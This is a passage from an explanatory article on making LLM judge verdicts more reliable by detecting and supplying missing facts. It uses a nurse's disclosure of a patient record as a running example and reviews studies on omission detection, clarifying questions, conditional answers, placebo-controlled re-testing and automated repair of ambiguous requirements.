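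| General | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| With definitions | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Aimed at omissions | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

Changing only the prompt varied the share of omissions caught by 59 percentage points. Defining the errors was clearly worthwhile, since it helped with all three types and caused no more false alarms. Aiming the prompt at omissions is harder to recommend. If half of the rationales had a gap, about 80% of the alarms from the second prompt would be correct, but only 64% of those from the third. False alarms do less harm here than in most uses of a judge model because each one only adds a candidate that the ranking can remove, though each also requires a test.

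Repeating the request helps less than one might expect. In a separate check, Park and colleagues asked about each of 50 omissions five times. The models identified the omission in 28% of the calls. If the misses were independent, the models would have caught about 80% of the omissions at least once, but they caught 42%. When a model missed an omission once, it usually missed it all five times. People did no better with the general question, noticing 39% of omissions compared with 69% of contradictions.

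Other studies found the same weakness in different kinds of text. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could tell what had been deleted from poems, number sequences and code changes. They did poorly, even though a simple comparison would have solved the task. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models reviewing lists of acceptable answers noticed wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. The models were also much better at judging whether a given item belonged on a list than at writing the whole list. Letting them reason first closed this gap when a compact rule defined the list, but a moral case seldom has such a rule.

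In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied judge models that compare a doctor's notes with a transcript of the consultation. They built 500 pairs of notes, with a known error in one note of each pair, and checked how often a judge scored the faulty note lower. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 79% to 94% when the error was an added or altered fact, but 50% to 63% when it was an omission (chance is 50%). Changing the wording, taking votes and optimising the prompt automatically did not make the judges usable for finding omissions.

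Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking whether the note contained each one did help. A system that did this in separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. A single prompt that described the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both methods still missed most of the notes with omissions, but a question like "Does the note mention the allergy?" gives the model a specific fact to look for, unlike "Is anything missing?"

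The nurse's case has no transcript to supply the list, but the rule can supply it. The HHS guidance on talking to relatives suggests asking whether the patient was present, whether she was able to make decisions, whether she had a chance to object, and whether she agreed. For each question, we can ask the model whether the case states the answer and, if not, what assumption its verdict relied on. This would put her ability to decide on the list even if it was an unstated assumption in all ten rationales. For a case without a written rule, someone who knows the field can write the questions, and "why" questions and generated contexts can add more. Before anyone phones the ward, we should merge any question that repeats one from the rationales, so that the person answering doesn't waste time on duplicates.

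## Supplying the missing context or leaving the question open

Once the list is down to two or three questions, we have to answer them or leave them open. In the nurse's case, the first question is whether the patient agreed. We can ask someone who knows, look it up, stipulate an answer, give a separate verdict for each possible answer, or let the model guess.

| Method | In the nurse's case | Cost | Authority behind the answer | Typical failure |
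|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Phone the ward or the patient | A delay and someone's time | First-hand knowledge | The person is vague, mistaken or has an interest in the answer |
| Look it up | Find the consent form in the patient's file | A search, and access to the file | The document | The document gives the general rule but not the fact |
| Stipulate | "Assume that the patient agreed" | Almost nothing | Whoever wrote the case | People apply the verdict to a real case where the assumption is false |
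| Answer each reading | Acceptable if she agreed, not acceptable if she refused | A longer answer | The rule alone, since the fact stays open | Too many versions, or one that nobody thought of |
| Let the model guess | The model supposes that she agreed | Almost nothing | None | A plausible guess passes for a fact |

### Asking, looking up and stipulating

Asking is usually the best way to learn what happened on a particular occasion, but it isn't always worthwhile. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) considers a clarifying question ideal when the model would otherwise have answered wrongly, the user can answer the question, the model could not have answered correctly without the reply (for example, by searching), and it knows enough to answer the clarified question. If the person who submitted the nurse's case knows only what they wrote, asking them about consent is pointless. And if the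 model doesn't know the hospital's policy, learning that the patient agreed out loud may not help it.

The same paper recommends asking the user when a model's answers vary because it interprets the question in different ways, and abstaining when they vary because it contradicts itself on the facts. For instance, the ward can't settle a disagreement between runs about what the privacy law says.

People don't always give useful answers. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tested models with six types of user, including some who were vague, contradicted themselves, got facts wrong or refused to answer. The models' accuracy dropped sharply on the second turn of the conversation and more steeply on the third. One precise question, such as "Did the patient say beforehand that this relative could see her record?", is therefore better than a long exchange about consent. It also matters whom we ask, because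 a nurse who faces a complaint has a reason to remember that the patient agreed. The patient or a written note is a better source.

Sometimes it's more efficient to answer first and let the user correct any mistake. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method, REVOIR, in a setting where users could easily correct an answer, and by its estimates there was often no benefit in asking first. Answering first suits a casual question about the nurse, but not a disciplinary letter. They also found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, so raising the effort setting is no substitute for deciding when to ask.

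We can look up a fact only if someone has recorded it. In experiments by Su and Cardie, retrieved passages helped less with ambiguous questions than with clear ones, probably because the missing information was the user's intent rather than background knowledge. Similarly, we can learn from a hospital's policy that consent must be in writing, but we need the patient's file to learn whether she gave it.

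People can legitimately stipulate a fact when they control the case, as the author of an exam question or a test scenario does. Nobody has that control over a real complaint, but an assumption such as "the patient agreed" can still help us explore one, as long as we state the assumption whenever we give the verdict.

### Writing a neutral clarification

Whatever the source of the missing fact, someone has to write it into the case, and the wording can also affect the verdict. In the dilemma about the girlfriend's tea, the man's closing remark did so.

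A neutral clarification states only the missing fact, without judging it morally. As in the single-fact test, it needs an opposite version that differs only in that fact. The table shows a good pair and a leading pair.

| | The patient agreed | The patient refused |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "The patient had told the nurse that this relative could see her record." | "The patient had told the nurse that this relative could not see her record." |
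| Leading | "The nurse respected the patient's wishes and shared the record only after getting proper consent." | "The nurse ignored the patient's wishes and exposed her private record." |

The neutral sentences differ only in the word "not". In the leading pair, "respected" and "ignored" already convey a judgement of the nurse, "proper" implies that the consent met the hospital's requirements, and "exposed" suggests that the patient came to harm. If the model answers yes to the first leading sentence, we can't tell whether it is responding to the patient's agreement or to the praise.

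It's best to write both versions before phoning the ward, so the answer can't influence the wording. Comparing them also exposes slanted words. "Proper", for example, has no counterpart in the version where she refused, which suggests it isn't part of the fact.

In the opposite version, "the patient had not agreed" could mean that she refused or that nobody asked her. The HHS guidance treats these cases differently, since a provider may sometimes judge that a patient who wasn't asked doesn't object. A third version is therefore useful: "Nobody had asked the patient whether this relative could see her record."

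The clarification should also be no more certain than its source. If the ward has no written note and one colleague thinks the patient agreed, the case should include exactly that. The verdict may then remain split, but the split would reflect real doubt about what happened.

A clarification can meet Tang and colleagues' conditions and still be leading. "The nurse did nothing wrong" leaves only one answer, but it supplies a verdict instead of a fact. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition depends on answers, so a valid clarification could in theory have an unrelated meaning. In practice, they avoid this by writing each clarification from the question and a specific answer. The risk of a leading clarification is greater when there are only two possible verdicts, because almost any slanted sentence will lead to one of them.

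### Answering each reading separately

If nobody can supply the fact, the answer can cover each possibility. In the benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, this counts as an appropriate response to an ambiguous question, as does asking for clarification. A single answer with no caveat counts as a failure. *CondAmbigQA* (2025) gives a format for such answers: each interpretation comes with its preconditions and its own answer, and every statement cites a source passage. For the nurse, this might read:

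- **If the patient had said that the relative could see the record:** acceptable.
- **If she had said that the relative could not see it:** not acceptable.
- **If nobody had asked her:** acceptable only if the nurse had good reason to think that she wouldn't object.

Each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of versions, so three facts give eight. It helps to include only the highest-ranked questions and to merge versions that lead to the same verdict.

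*Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) uses three prompts to produce conditional answers. The first instructs the model to list what it would need to know, without solving the problem. The second has it label each item as supported or missing, using only the question and what clearly follows from it. The third has it answer using only the supported items. If an essential item is missing, the model should give a conditional answer or explain why it can't give an exact one. In the nurse's case, "the nurse showed the record to a relative" is supported and "the patient agreed" is missing. The final answer should be that the act was acceptable if the patient agreed, and that the case does not establish whether she did.

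The first theorem shows that the answer will depend on no unsupported assumption if every label is correct. This follows almost directly from the design, since the last step may use only items that passed the check. Getting the labels right is difficult because the model that tends to make assumptions also has to notice them. If it wrongly labels consent as supported, the procedure offers no protection against that assumption. A second theorem, for imperfect labels, limits the extra error to the sum of the error from unsupported assumptions that the check misses and the error from supported facts that it wrongly removes.

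Abdaljalil and colleagues tested the method on three small models and three sets of school mathematics problems. Mistral 7B scored 48%, 64% and 74%, which was 4 to 8 percentage points better than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The gains of up to 45 points reported in the abstract are relative to self-consistency, which takes the most common of 20 answers and often did worse than ordinary reasoning in these tests. Phi-3.5, the most capable model, improved only marginally. The results suggest that the procedure reduces mistakes in reasoning, but they provide little evidence of how well it handles a missing fact, because the problems were standard ones with nothing deliberately removed.

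### Letting the model clarify the question itself

Self-clarification can work well when a question has one sensible meaning and the model has misread it. In *Rephrase and Respond*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, when asked whether Mother Teresa was born in an even month, sometimes misread "even month" as a month with an even number of days. To fix this, they had the model rephrase and expand the question before answering it. The method can use a single prompt, or two steps where the second prompt contains both the original question and the rephrased one.

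With the single prompt, GPT-4's average accuracy on ten tasks rose from 65% to 90%. Its accuracy rose from 21% to 87% at joining the last letters of four names, but only from 84% to 85% on commonsense questions. Weaker models gained less, and GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, an open model, became slightly worse at judging whether statements about sport were plausible. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra working rather than from clarification, since joining letters has little ambiguity to resolve.

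Rephrasing the question can't establish whether the patient agreed. The two-step prompt requires the model to keep all the information in the original question but doesn't forbid adding more. A model might expand the nurse's case into "Was it acceptable for the nurse to show the record to a relative with the patient's consent?" This is useful because, as Deng and colleagues point out, a rephrased question lets people see how the model understood the original, including what it assumed. But the assumption is no more likely to be true than before, and a verdict on the new question may not apply to the nurse. It would be better to show the rephrased question to someone who knows what happened and ask whether it is right.

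Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, proposed a related method, disambiguate-then-answer. The model first states one interpretation of the question, then answers the question under that interpretation. To decide whether to trust the answer, the researchers drew ten more samples and counted how many gave the same answer. On AmbigQA, this let Google's PaLM answer 26% of the questions while staying at least 80% accurate, compared with 17% when they used the probability PaLM assigned to its answer. For a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions, the figures were 53% and 27%.

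These results support counting repeated answers as a measure of confidence, but they don't show that the model guessed what the user meant. An answer counted as correct if it fit any accepted interpretation, so in the nurse's case, a yes that assumes consent and a no that assumes refusal would both be correct. A stricter score required the answer to fit the accepted interpretation closest to the one the model had stated, but the model's statement still determined which one that was. The method was also poor at detecting ambiguity. The best technique was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous.

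Tang and colleagues later developed a more thorough form of self-clarification, CircleClar. The model lists possible answers to a question, writes a clarification that should lead to each, and then answers the clarified questions. CircleClar keeps only the answers that the model reliably gives again. The model should give the answer if one remains, ask the user which interpretation they meant if several remain, and abstain if none remain. This worked better in most tests than just telling the model when to answer, ask or abstain.

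The method helps weaker models most, because the check mainly removes invented answers and stronger models invent fewer. On a carefully checked set of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 with CircleClar scored 68.9 out of 100 for finding the right set of answers, compared with 68.5 when it listed the possible answers once. Tang and colleagues also warn that a model can repeat the same factual error every time. For the nurse, CircleClar might link "acceptable" to consent and "not acceptable" to refusal, and so recommend asking, but it could not determine which applies.

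### Training models to ask

Researchers have also trained models to ask for missing information. The trained models did well but asked some unnecessary questions. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduces AskBench, a benchmark built from existing questions in mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. A language model removed or blurred details in each question and listed what was now missing. A judge model then played the user, revealing only the details the tested model asked for, and graded the final answer.

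The researchers used similar lists to train a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. The model earned 1 point for a question that covered every missing detail and 0.8 for one that covered some, and it lost 0.8 for one that covered none. It lost 2 points for answering too early. On the last turn, it earned 1 point for a correct answer, lost 1 for a wrong answer and lost 2 for asking another question.

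Accuracy on the incomplete questions rose from 33% to 62%. The share of answers that the model gave only after obtaining every missing detail rose from 21% to 68%. But some of the gain in accuracy probably came from better knowledge, because the trained model also did much better on complete questions. Its accuracy on medical exam questions, for example, rose from 65% to 94%.

The trained model asked unnecessary questions, meaning questions asked after it had every missing detail, in 3% of conversations, up from 0.3%. A second version, trained to correct false claims in the user's question, was about as accurate on the incomplete questions but asked unnecessary questions in 14% of conversations. When the user's question contained false claims, it asked unnecessary questions in 46% of conversations.

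Both versions also asked unnecessary questions when nothing was missing. On another benchmark, the original model answered every clear request directly, but the trained versions did so for 62.5% and 50% of them. All the reported shares of clear requests are multiples of 12.5%, so they may be based on very few requests. Still, the training examples were deliberately flawed, so the models would have had little practice in recognising a complete question.

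In *Reasoning While Asking*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to pause its reasoning and ask questions. They found the steps in existing reasoning traces where the model was least certain, and had another model insert a question and a reply at those points. They trained the model on these examples, then trained it further with a simulated user, rewarding correct answers and adding a bonus if its questions were helpful and few.

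In conversations about mathematics problems, it reached an accuracy of 32.7%, compared with 22.9% for the best alternative. The abstract presents the 32.7% score as the gain, but the gain was 9.8 percentage points. A version trained without a user to question scored 20.8%, which is good evidence that real replies help more than a model's own guesses. The same was true for programming, where the scores were 22.9% with a user and 10.9% without, but in document editing the two versions did about equally well.

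The balance between the rewards mattered. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only helpful questions, the average conversation grew from 1.8 turns to 2.6. When they rewarded only brevity, accuracy fell to 25.1%. In a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 49% of ambiguous questions and answered 71% of clear ones directly. GPT-4o asked about 15% of the ambiguous questions and answered 96% of the clear ones directly. The trained model noticed many more ambiguities but also asked for clarification on 29% of the clear questions. If a judge model did the same with complaints to a hospital, 100 clear complaints would lead to 29 needless phone calls. Ranking the model's questions by their effect on the verdict before anyone calls would avoid many of these calls.

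Both studies relied mostly on simulated users, which can make asking look more useful than it is. On trivia questions, the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' model rose from 20% before training to 46% when GPT-4o-mini played the user. Trivia questions seldom depend on something only the user knows, so the simulated user was probably revealing answers. In a blinded study with eight people, participants preferred the trained model in 52% of comparisons and the original reasoning model in 20%, but all eight were members of the research group.

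### The case against settling contested terms

All these methods work best when the question has a definite answer that someone could find. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that some terms have several legitimate meanings, and that it can be harmful for a model to settle on one. In this "ambiguity collapse", the model's choice bypasses the ways people normally debate and justify what a term should mean. In the nurse's case, "acceptable" could mean lawful, permitted by the hospital or considerate towards the patient. Learning that the patient agreed does not show which of these the question is about.

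Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an American insurance dispute about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. Judge Kevin Newsom consulted ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". They question whether the word has one right meaning, whereas critics of judges consulting models usually question whether a model can reliably identify it. A judge would normally compare several definitions and publish reasons for choosing one, which others could criticise or appeal, but if a model only answers yes, readers can't see that there was a choice.

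People and institutions settle ambiguities all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences when a model does it. A single model answers a huge number of people, so its choices spread widely. People tend to treat its polished answers as final. And there is usually no procedure, like a court appeal, for challenging its interpretation.

This is also an objection to rewriting rules until judge models agree. When He and colleagues tested a principle about what benefits humanity, the models disagreed on 85% of scenarios. He and colleagues treated this as inconsistency to reduce, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see it as a sign that reasonable people can disagree about the principle. They think agreement between the models might be even more worrying, because it would suggest a consensus that doesn't exist.

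The argument is persuasive for terms like "acceptable", but the paper is conceptual and does not measure how often these harms occur. Disagreement between models is also weak evidence of reasonable disagreement between people, since models change their verdicts for reasons as trivial as the position of the instructions. The objection applies if both sides give interpretations that an informed person could defend, but not if one side has misread the case, and we need the rationales to tell which has happened. The objection also doesn't apply to consent, because whether the patient agreed is a matter of fact. Gur-Arieh and colleagues themselves accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful.

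Defining a term doesn't always remove the problem. Some terms have several meanings, while vague terms have a clear meaning but unclear boundaries. For example, a policy could define consent as a clear sign of agreement and still leave it uncertain whether a nod from a drowsy patient counts.

### When to report a split verdict

A split verdict is the right answer when the verdict depends on a fact that nobody can supply. It is also right when the facts are complete but the rationales rely on different defensible interpretations or values, and nobody with the authority to choose between them has done so.

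The report should explain why the answers split instead of just giving a tally such as "Eleven of 20 runs answered yes," which describes only the model's behavior. Readers can learn about the case from an explanation such as "Acceptable under the privacy law, because the patient did not object, but not under the hospital's policy, which requires written consent."

A split in the verdicts can also show which cases need human review. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation system in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy. The baseline runs with different wordings could identify complaints about nurses that need human review in the same way.

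A manager who must decide whether to discipline the nurse could object that leaving the question open isn't an option. That is often true, and the paper on Audit-of-Understanding includes a simple rule for weighing it. Suppose that a wrong verdict costs 1 and withholding a verdict costs λ, a number between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the best available verdict is correct, then we should withhold it when

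p ≤ 1 − λ

If waiting would do a fifth as much damage as a wrong decision (λ = 0.2), a verdict needs to be more than 80% likely to be correct. Suppose the act was acceptable only with consent. A 95% chance that the patient agreed is then enough to judge it acceptable, but a 50% chance is not. If waiting would do almost as much damage as a wrong decision, λ is close to 1 and the manager should nearly always decide. The probability has to come from evidence such as hospital records, not from the 11 to 9 split.

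This rule gives equal weight to wrongly punishing the nurse and wrongly clearing her. If one is worse, the manager can use a burden of proof, for example by rejecting the complaint unless there is evidence that the patient objected. The manager can then reach a single verdict without claiming to know whether the patient agreed.

A probability doesn't help with a contested term, because no further fact would make one interpretation correct. Someone with authority has to choose an interpretation, say that they chose it, and explain why. They can also limit which cases the choice covers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention judges who decide only the dispute in front of them and avoid broad theoretical statements, so that later courts can return to the larger question. The manager could do the same by writing: "We judged this complaint under the hospital's written policy. We have not decided whether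 spoken consent should be enough in other cases."

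## Asking again and testing whether the verdicts improved

Suppose the ward finds a note saying that the patient had told the nurse this relative could see her record. We add this fact to the case, start a new conversation and ask for the verdict 20 times. The original description got 11 yes answers. If the new one gets 20, the increase could come from the fact about consent, from the case being longer, or from an update to the model since the baseline.

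We run the original case again on the same day to rule out the last explanation. All runs use the baseline's format and settings and leave out the old rationales.

### Four versions of the case

The table shows a full test of the nurse's case, with invented results for 20 runs of each version.

| Version | Added sentence | Yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 11 |
| Placebo | "The patient had told the nurse that this ward had a pleasant view." | 12 |
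| Clarification | "The patient had told the nurse that this relative could see her record." | 20 |
| Opposite | "The patient had told the nurse that this relative could not see her record." | 0 |

Comparing the original with the placebo shows the effect of adding a sentence, regardless of its content. Here the difference is well within chance. The placebo matches the clarification in length and opening, so both imply that the patient was awake and talking to the nurse. That implication alone could affect the verdict, and a placebo about the floor plan would not have revealed that effect.

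Comparing the placebo with the clarification shows the effect of what the patient said about her record. The opposite version works as it did in the single-fact test. If the opposite version and the clarification had each produced 18 yes answers, the model would have been reacting to the mention of consent rather than to the patient's wishes.

These 80 runs can show that the verdict depends on consent, but not that it is now correct. To find out whether clarification makes verdicts more accurate, we need many cases for which someone else has established the right answer.

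### How much of the gain comes from the content

Suppose a hospital has 200 past complaints about staff who showed patients' records to relatives. A privacy officer read the full file for each and decided whether the disclosure was acceptable, without seeing any model's verdict. We give the model a short description of each case that doesn't mention whether the patient agreed. We then repeat this twice, first with a placebo and then with the file's answer about whether the patient agreed.

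| Version | Verdicts that match the officer's | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 124 | 62% |
| Placebo | 132 | 66% |
| Clarification | 148 | 74% |

The clarification raises accuracy by 12 percentage points over the original, but the placebo alone raises it by 4, so 8 of the 12 points come from the content. This subtraction assumes the clarification and the placebo have the same side effects, which is why they need to be so similar.

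The 8-point gain is also uncertain. Suppose the clarification corrects 26 verdicts that were wrong with the placebo and spoils 10 that were right. The 95% confidence interval for the gain then runs from about 2 to 14 points. With only 50 cases and the same proportions, it would run from about −4 to 20, and we couldn't tell whether the content helped.

For the opposite version, the officer has to decide each case again as if the patient had said the reverse. If the model applies the fact properly, it should match these new decisions about 74% of the time. If it matches them much less often, the model may be using the fact only when the fact supports the verdict it would have given anyway.

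### Testing on new cases

We can't test a clarification on the same cases we used to find the ambiguity, because we may have chosen a question or a wording that happens to suit them. In the hospital example, we should choose the question about consent and the wording of the answer using complaints that we won't use in the test.

Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, tested clarified rules in this way using two published codebooks, which are written rules for sorting texts into categories. One covers reports of political violence in Pakistan. Its instruction to choose "assassination" when a body is found with bullet wounds omitted the requirement that somebody had singled out the victim. Tai and Li found such gaps by reviewing a model's errors on 573 reports. They decided which entries to revise, and in what order, before looking at results on 1,045 other reports with expert labels.

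They measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a category's items that the model finds with the share of its choices that are right. After they clarified "assassination" and the catch-all category "other", the F1 for "other" rose from 0.40 to 0.57 on the first set of reports and from 0.43 to 0.54 on the new reports. The gain on the new reports is smaller, as one would expect if the revisions partly fitted the reports that inspired them, but its confidence interval excludes zero.

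A clarification that helps one model can hurt another. In the second codebook, which is used to sort politicians' statements about European summits, a revision based on errors by Google's Gemma raised Gemma's F1 for one category by 0.044 but lowered F1 for Meta's Llama by 0.029. So it's best to run the test on the model that will give the verdicts. Tai and Li also warn that a higher score means only that the model reproduces the existing labels better. The labels could be wrong, or could reflect habits that the coders never wrote down.

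### Accuracy can rise without the model following the text

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on sorting political events in news reports into 15 categories, such as "protest" and "threaten". With only the category names, the average F1 was 0.457. Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633, so clarifying the categories seems to have helped considerably.

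They then shuffled the category names among the definitions, so that the definition of protest, for instance, was labelled "mobilize". A model that followed the definitions would have given the new names. The models scored only 0.08 with the full codebook and at most 0.19 with other ways of presenting it. With meaningless names such as "LABEL_1", they scored 0.52 with the full codebook, so they did use the definitions to some extent, but familiar names seem to have outweighed them. The test somewhat exaggerates the influence of familiar names, because some of the original names remained elsewhere in the instructions. The models also had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

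Another of their checks would work as a second placebo. Reversing the order of the entries, which adds no information, changed 21.2% of the answers on 312 examples. Accuracy barely moved, from 0.619 to 0.625, because about as many answers improved as got worse. That might be acceptable for someone grading thousands of items. But for the nurse, a verdict that depends on the order of the hospital's rules is a serious problem, and the average accuracy would hide it.

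### Repairing ambiguous descriptions of programs

The closest measured analogue to the loop comes from programming, where tests can show whether a program is right. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, built SpecFix, a system that edits ambiguous requirements, the written descriptions of what a program should do. It works as follows:

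1. A model writes 20 programs from the same requirement.
2. SpecFix runs them on test inputs and groups together the programs that give the same outputs. Each group represents one interpretation.
3. It checks the groups against the examples of inputs and outputs that the requirement contains. If any group passes all of them, it selects the largest such group. If none does, it has the model correct a program from the most common group.
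4. It shows the model the selected program alongside the rejected ones, and asks for the smallest edit to the requirement that would allow only the selected behaviour.
5. It samples programs from the edited requirement to see whether they agree more and fit the examples better. It can repeat the process up to three times.

One requirement asked for a program to remove repeating connections from a list. This could mean deleting every connection that appears more than once, or keeping the first copy of each. An example in the requirement showed that the first reading was right, but all 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 followed the second. Because they all agreed, the entropy was zero even though every program was wrong. SpecFix added "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input", and the model then wrote correct programs.

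Jia and colleagues tested SpecFix with three models on 542 standard programming problems, and graded the programs with hidden tests that differed from the examples. SpecFix changed 23.93% of the requirements on average. On those, the rate of success at the first attempt rose from about 46% to 61%, a relative improvement of 33.66%. The abstract also reports an absolute gain of 4.3% across all the problems, but the detailed results give an average gain of 3.6 percentage points, and the 4.3% matches the relative gain.

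The edited requirements also helped when a different model wrote the program. Success improved by 9.6% on average, or about 5 percentage points, although it fell in 3 of the 12 combinations of models. This was about a third of the gain when the editing model wrote the program itself. The difference suggests that some edits fixed a real gap in the requirement while others corrected the editing model's own misreading. However, the other models also had less room to improve because they did better on the original requirements.

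SpecFix finds ambiguity by comparing outputs, without asking the model for its reasons. This works because running a program shows which interpretation it implements. A bare "yes" about the nurse doesn't show whether the model assumed consent, so for verdicts the interpretation has to come from the rationales.

### Why asking the model for clarifications did worse

Jia and colleagues compared SpecFix with an adaptation of *ClarifyGPT* (2023). The original system treats a requirement as ambiguous if the sampled programs behave in at least two ways, and then has the model write questions to distinguish them. In the adapted version, the model answered the questions itself, using the examples in the requirement, and added the answers to the text.

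In one case, the requirement said to swap the case of all letters and replace all vowels, without making clear that the program should do both, one after the other. Only 10% of DeepSeek-V3's programs did this. The adapted ClarifyGPT asked five questions, but no answer to four of them would have changed the program. Its answer to the one useful question was inconclusive, and the success rate fell to zero. SpecFix inserted "Additionally" between the two instructions, and all the programs were then correct.

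The overall results are consistent with this single case. The adapted ClarifyGPT cut the entropy roughly in half or more with every model, but success on the full sets of problems changed by between −0.6 and +1.2 points. An even simpler method, in which the model decided whether each requirement was ambiguous and rewrote it using the most likely meaning, lowered the success rate in all six combinations of model and problem set. The entropy fell in five of them, so someone who measured only agreement would have counted those five as improvements.

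The experiment had no control for the effect of adding text, but the adapted ClarifyGPT partly serves as one. With GPT-4o, it made the requirements 262% longer on one set of problems and 577% longer on the other, compared with 66% and 237% for SpecFix. Extra text alone therefore doesn't explain SpecFix's gains.

In a further test with GPT-4o on one set of problems, editing requirements only to make the programs agree improved success by 0.9%, editing them only to match the examples improved it by 4.2%, and doing both improved it by 6.8%. The gains probably came largely from the examples, which were evidence of what the author wanted, much as the note from the ward is evidence of what the patient wanted. Making the verdicts on the nurse agree without such evidence would probably achieve little.

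### Adding context for evaluators

Judge models evaluate many texts that, unlike programs, have no single right answer. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when evaluators know more about what the user wanted. For example, a good answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the user has high blood pressure, so they added a follow-up question about this and the answer "Yes".

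The study used 1,881 vague queries from five collections used to test language models. For each query, models wrote up to ten follow-up questions with possible answers, and GPT-4o chose a consistent combination of answers. In a check of 154 queries, most human reviewers considered about 76% of the questions important. Evaluators then compared responses from two models, with or without the follow-up questions and chosen answers as context. In one setting, only the evaluators saw this context, so the responses stayed the same. In another, the models that wrote the responses saw it too.

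With context, agreement among judge models rose by 3 to 11 percentage points, and every increase was statistically significant. Agreement among people rose by 3 to 9 points, but only one of the six increases was significant. Evaluators also relied less on style and more on content when they explained their choices.

The rankings also changed. Without context, the judge models preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39%. When both the responses and the evaluation used the context, they preferred GPT-4o by 68% to 32%, and the human evaluators switched to GPT-4o too. Some of that change came from better responses, so the effect on judging alone is clearer when only the evaluators had the context. The table shows the percentage that preferred each model, with ties left out.

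| Models compared | Judge models, no context | Judge models, with context | People, no context | People, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39 / 53 | 54 / 46 | 40 / 49 | 41 / 51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | 47.4 / 47.1 | 45 / 55 | 59 / 38 | 46 / 36 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | 55 / 39 | 47 / 53 | 39 / 54 | 37 / 50 |

The judge models changed their favourite in all three pairs, while the human judges kept theirs. The models had been almost tied on the second pair, however. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that judge models check more systematically than people do whether a response meets each stated condition, which would also explain why the models agreed more. Giving the judges a placebo list of conditions unrelated to the query could have tested this.

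The experiment also can't show which set of rankings was better, because the context described an invented user and nobody knew what the real one wanted. The equivalent in the nurse's case would be to stipulate that the patient agreed and then find that the judges disagreed less. The models are old now, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that a change in verdicts is an improvement.

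### When context helps safety judges

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, had both expert labels and a placebo. It tested 13 judge models on whether requests to a chatbot were safe. Many of the requests contained slang or references that a judge might not know, and human annotators had written short explanations of them. In one request, "learn Chinese" was sports slang telling a player that he was bad enough to end up playing in China. The judges saw each request with no explanation, with the right one, or with one taken from another request. These shuffled explanations make a good placebo because they have the same style and typical length as the real ones.

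On 194 English requests with references from after July 2024, the right explanations raised the average F1 by 0.06, or about 10%. Shuffled explanations made almost no difference, so the gain came from their content. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, even the right explanations had no significant effect.

This is probably because the judges already understood most of the second set. About half of those requests needed local knowledge, but nobody had selected them for being unfamiliar to the models. Around 25% of the words in the English set were missing from a large sample of web text, compared with about 3% in the second set. Within each set, judges also changed their verdicts more often when a request contained rare words. Word frequency fits the pattern well, but it is only a rough guide to what a model knows, since a common word can have a new meaning.

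The patient's consent resembles the newer slang, since no model could have learned about it in training. A reminder of what the privacy law says is more like the familiar slang and would probably change little. The explanations also affected models differently, raising the score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS by 0.09 and slightly lowering that of Alibaba's Qwen3.

The judges responded less to changes in the rules. Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of "unsafe", for example by making all mentions of sexual content unsafe and all mentions of self-harm safe. On the multilingual set, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new definitions, but changed only about 5%. They were equally accurate with and without the ordinary definition in the prompt, so only a changed definition could test whether they were using it.

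When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2", the judges followed the changed definitions more than twice as often. Accuracy improved in eight of ten comparisons but fell from 68% to 49% in one. If a clarified rule doesn't change the nurse's verdict, it may be worth replacing "acceptable" with a neutral label before concluding that the clarification was wrong.

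### Has anyone tested the whole loop?

No study seems to have tested the full procedure on missing facts about cases, from comparing a model's rationales to looking up the answer and asking again with a placebo. The closest is *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which is about unclear rules. The researchers worked with two education experts who were developing a codebook to label what tutors do in mathematics lessons, such as giving a hint or praising effort.

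Six models used an early version of the codebook to label 6,595 remarks by tutors, and gave a short rationale for each label. The researchers used entropy to find the remarks on which the models disagreed most. GPT-5.6 Sol read these remarks and their rationales, described the recurring ambiguities, and wrote six questions about each of 12 labels. The experts each spent about three hours answering the questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol revised the codebook. The six models then labelled 4,032 other remarks that the experts had already labelled.

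| Codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Revised by the model alone | 53.1% |
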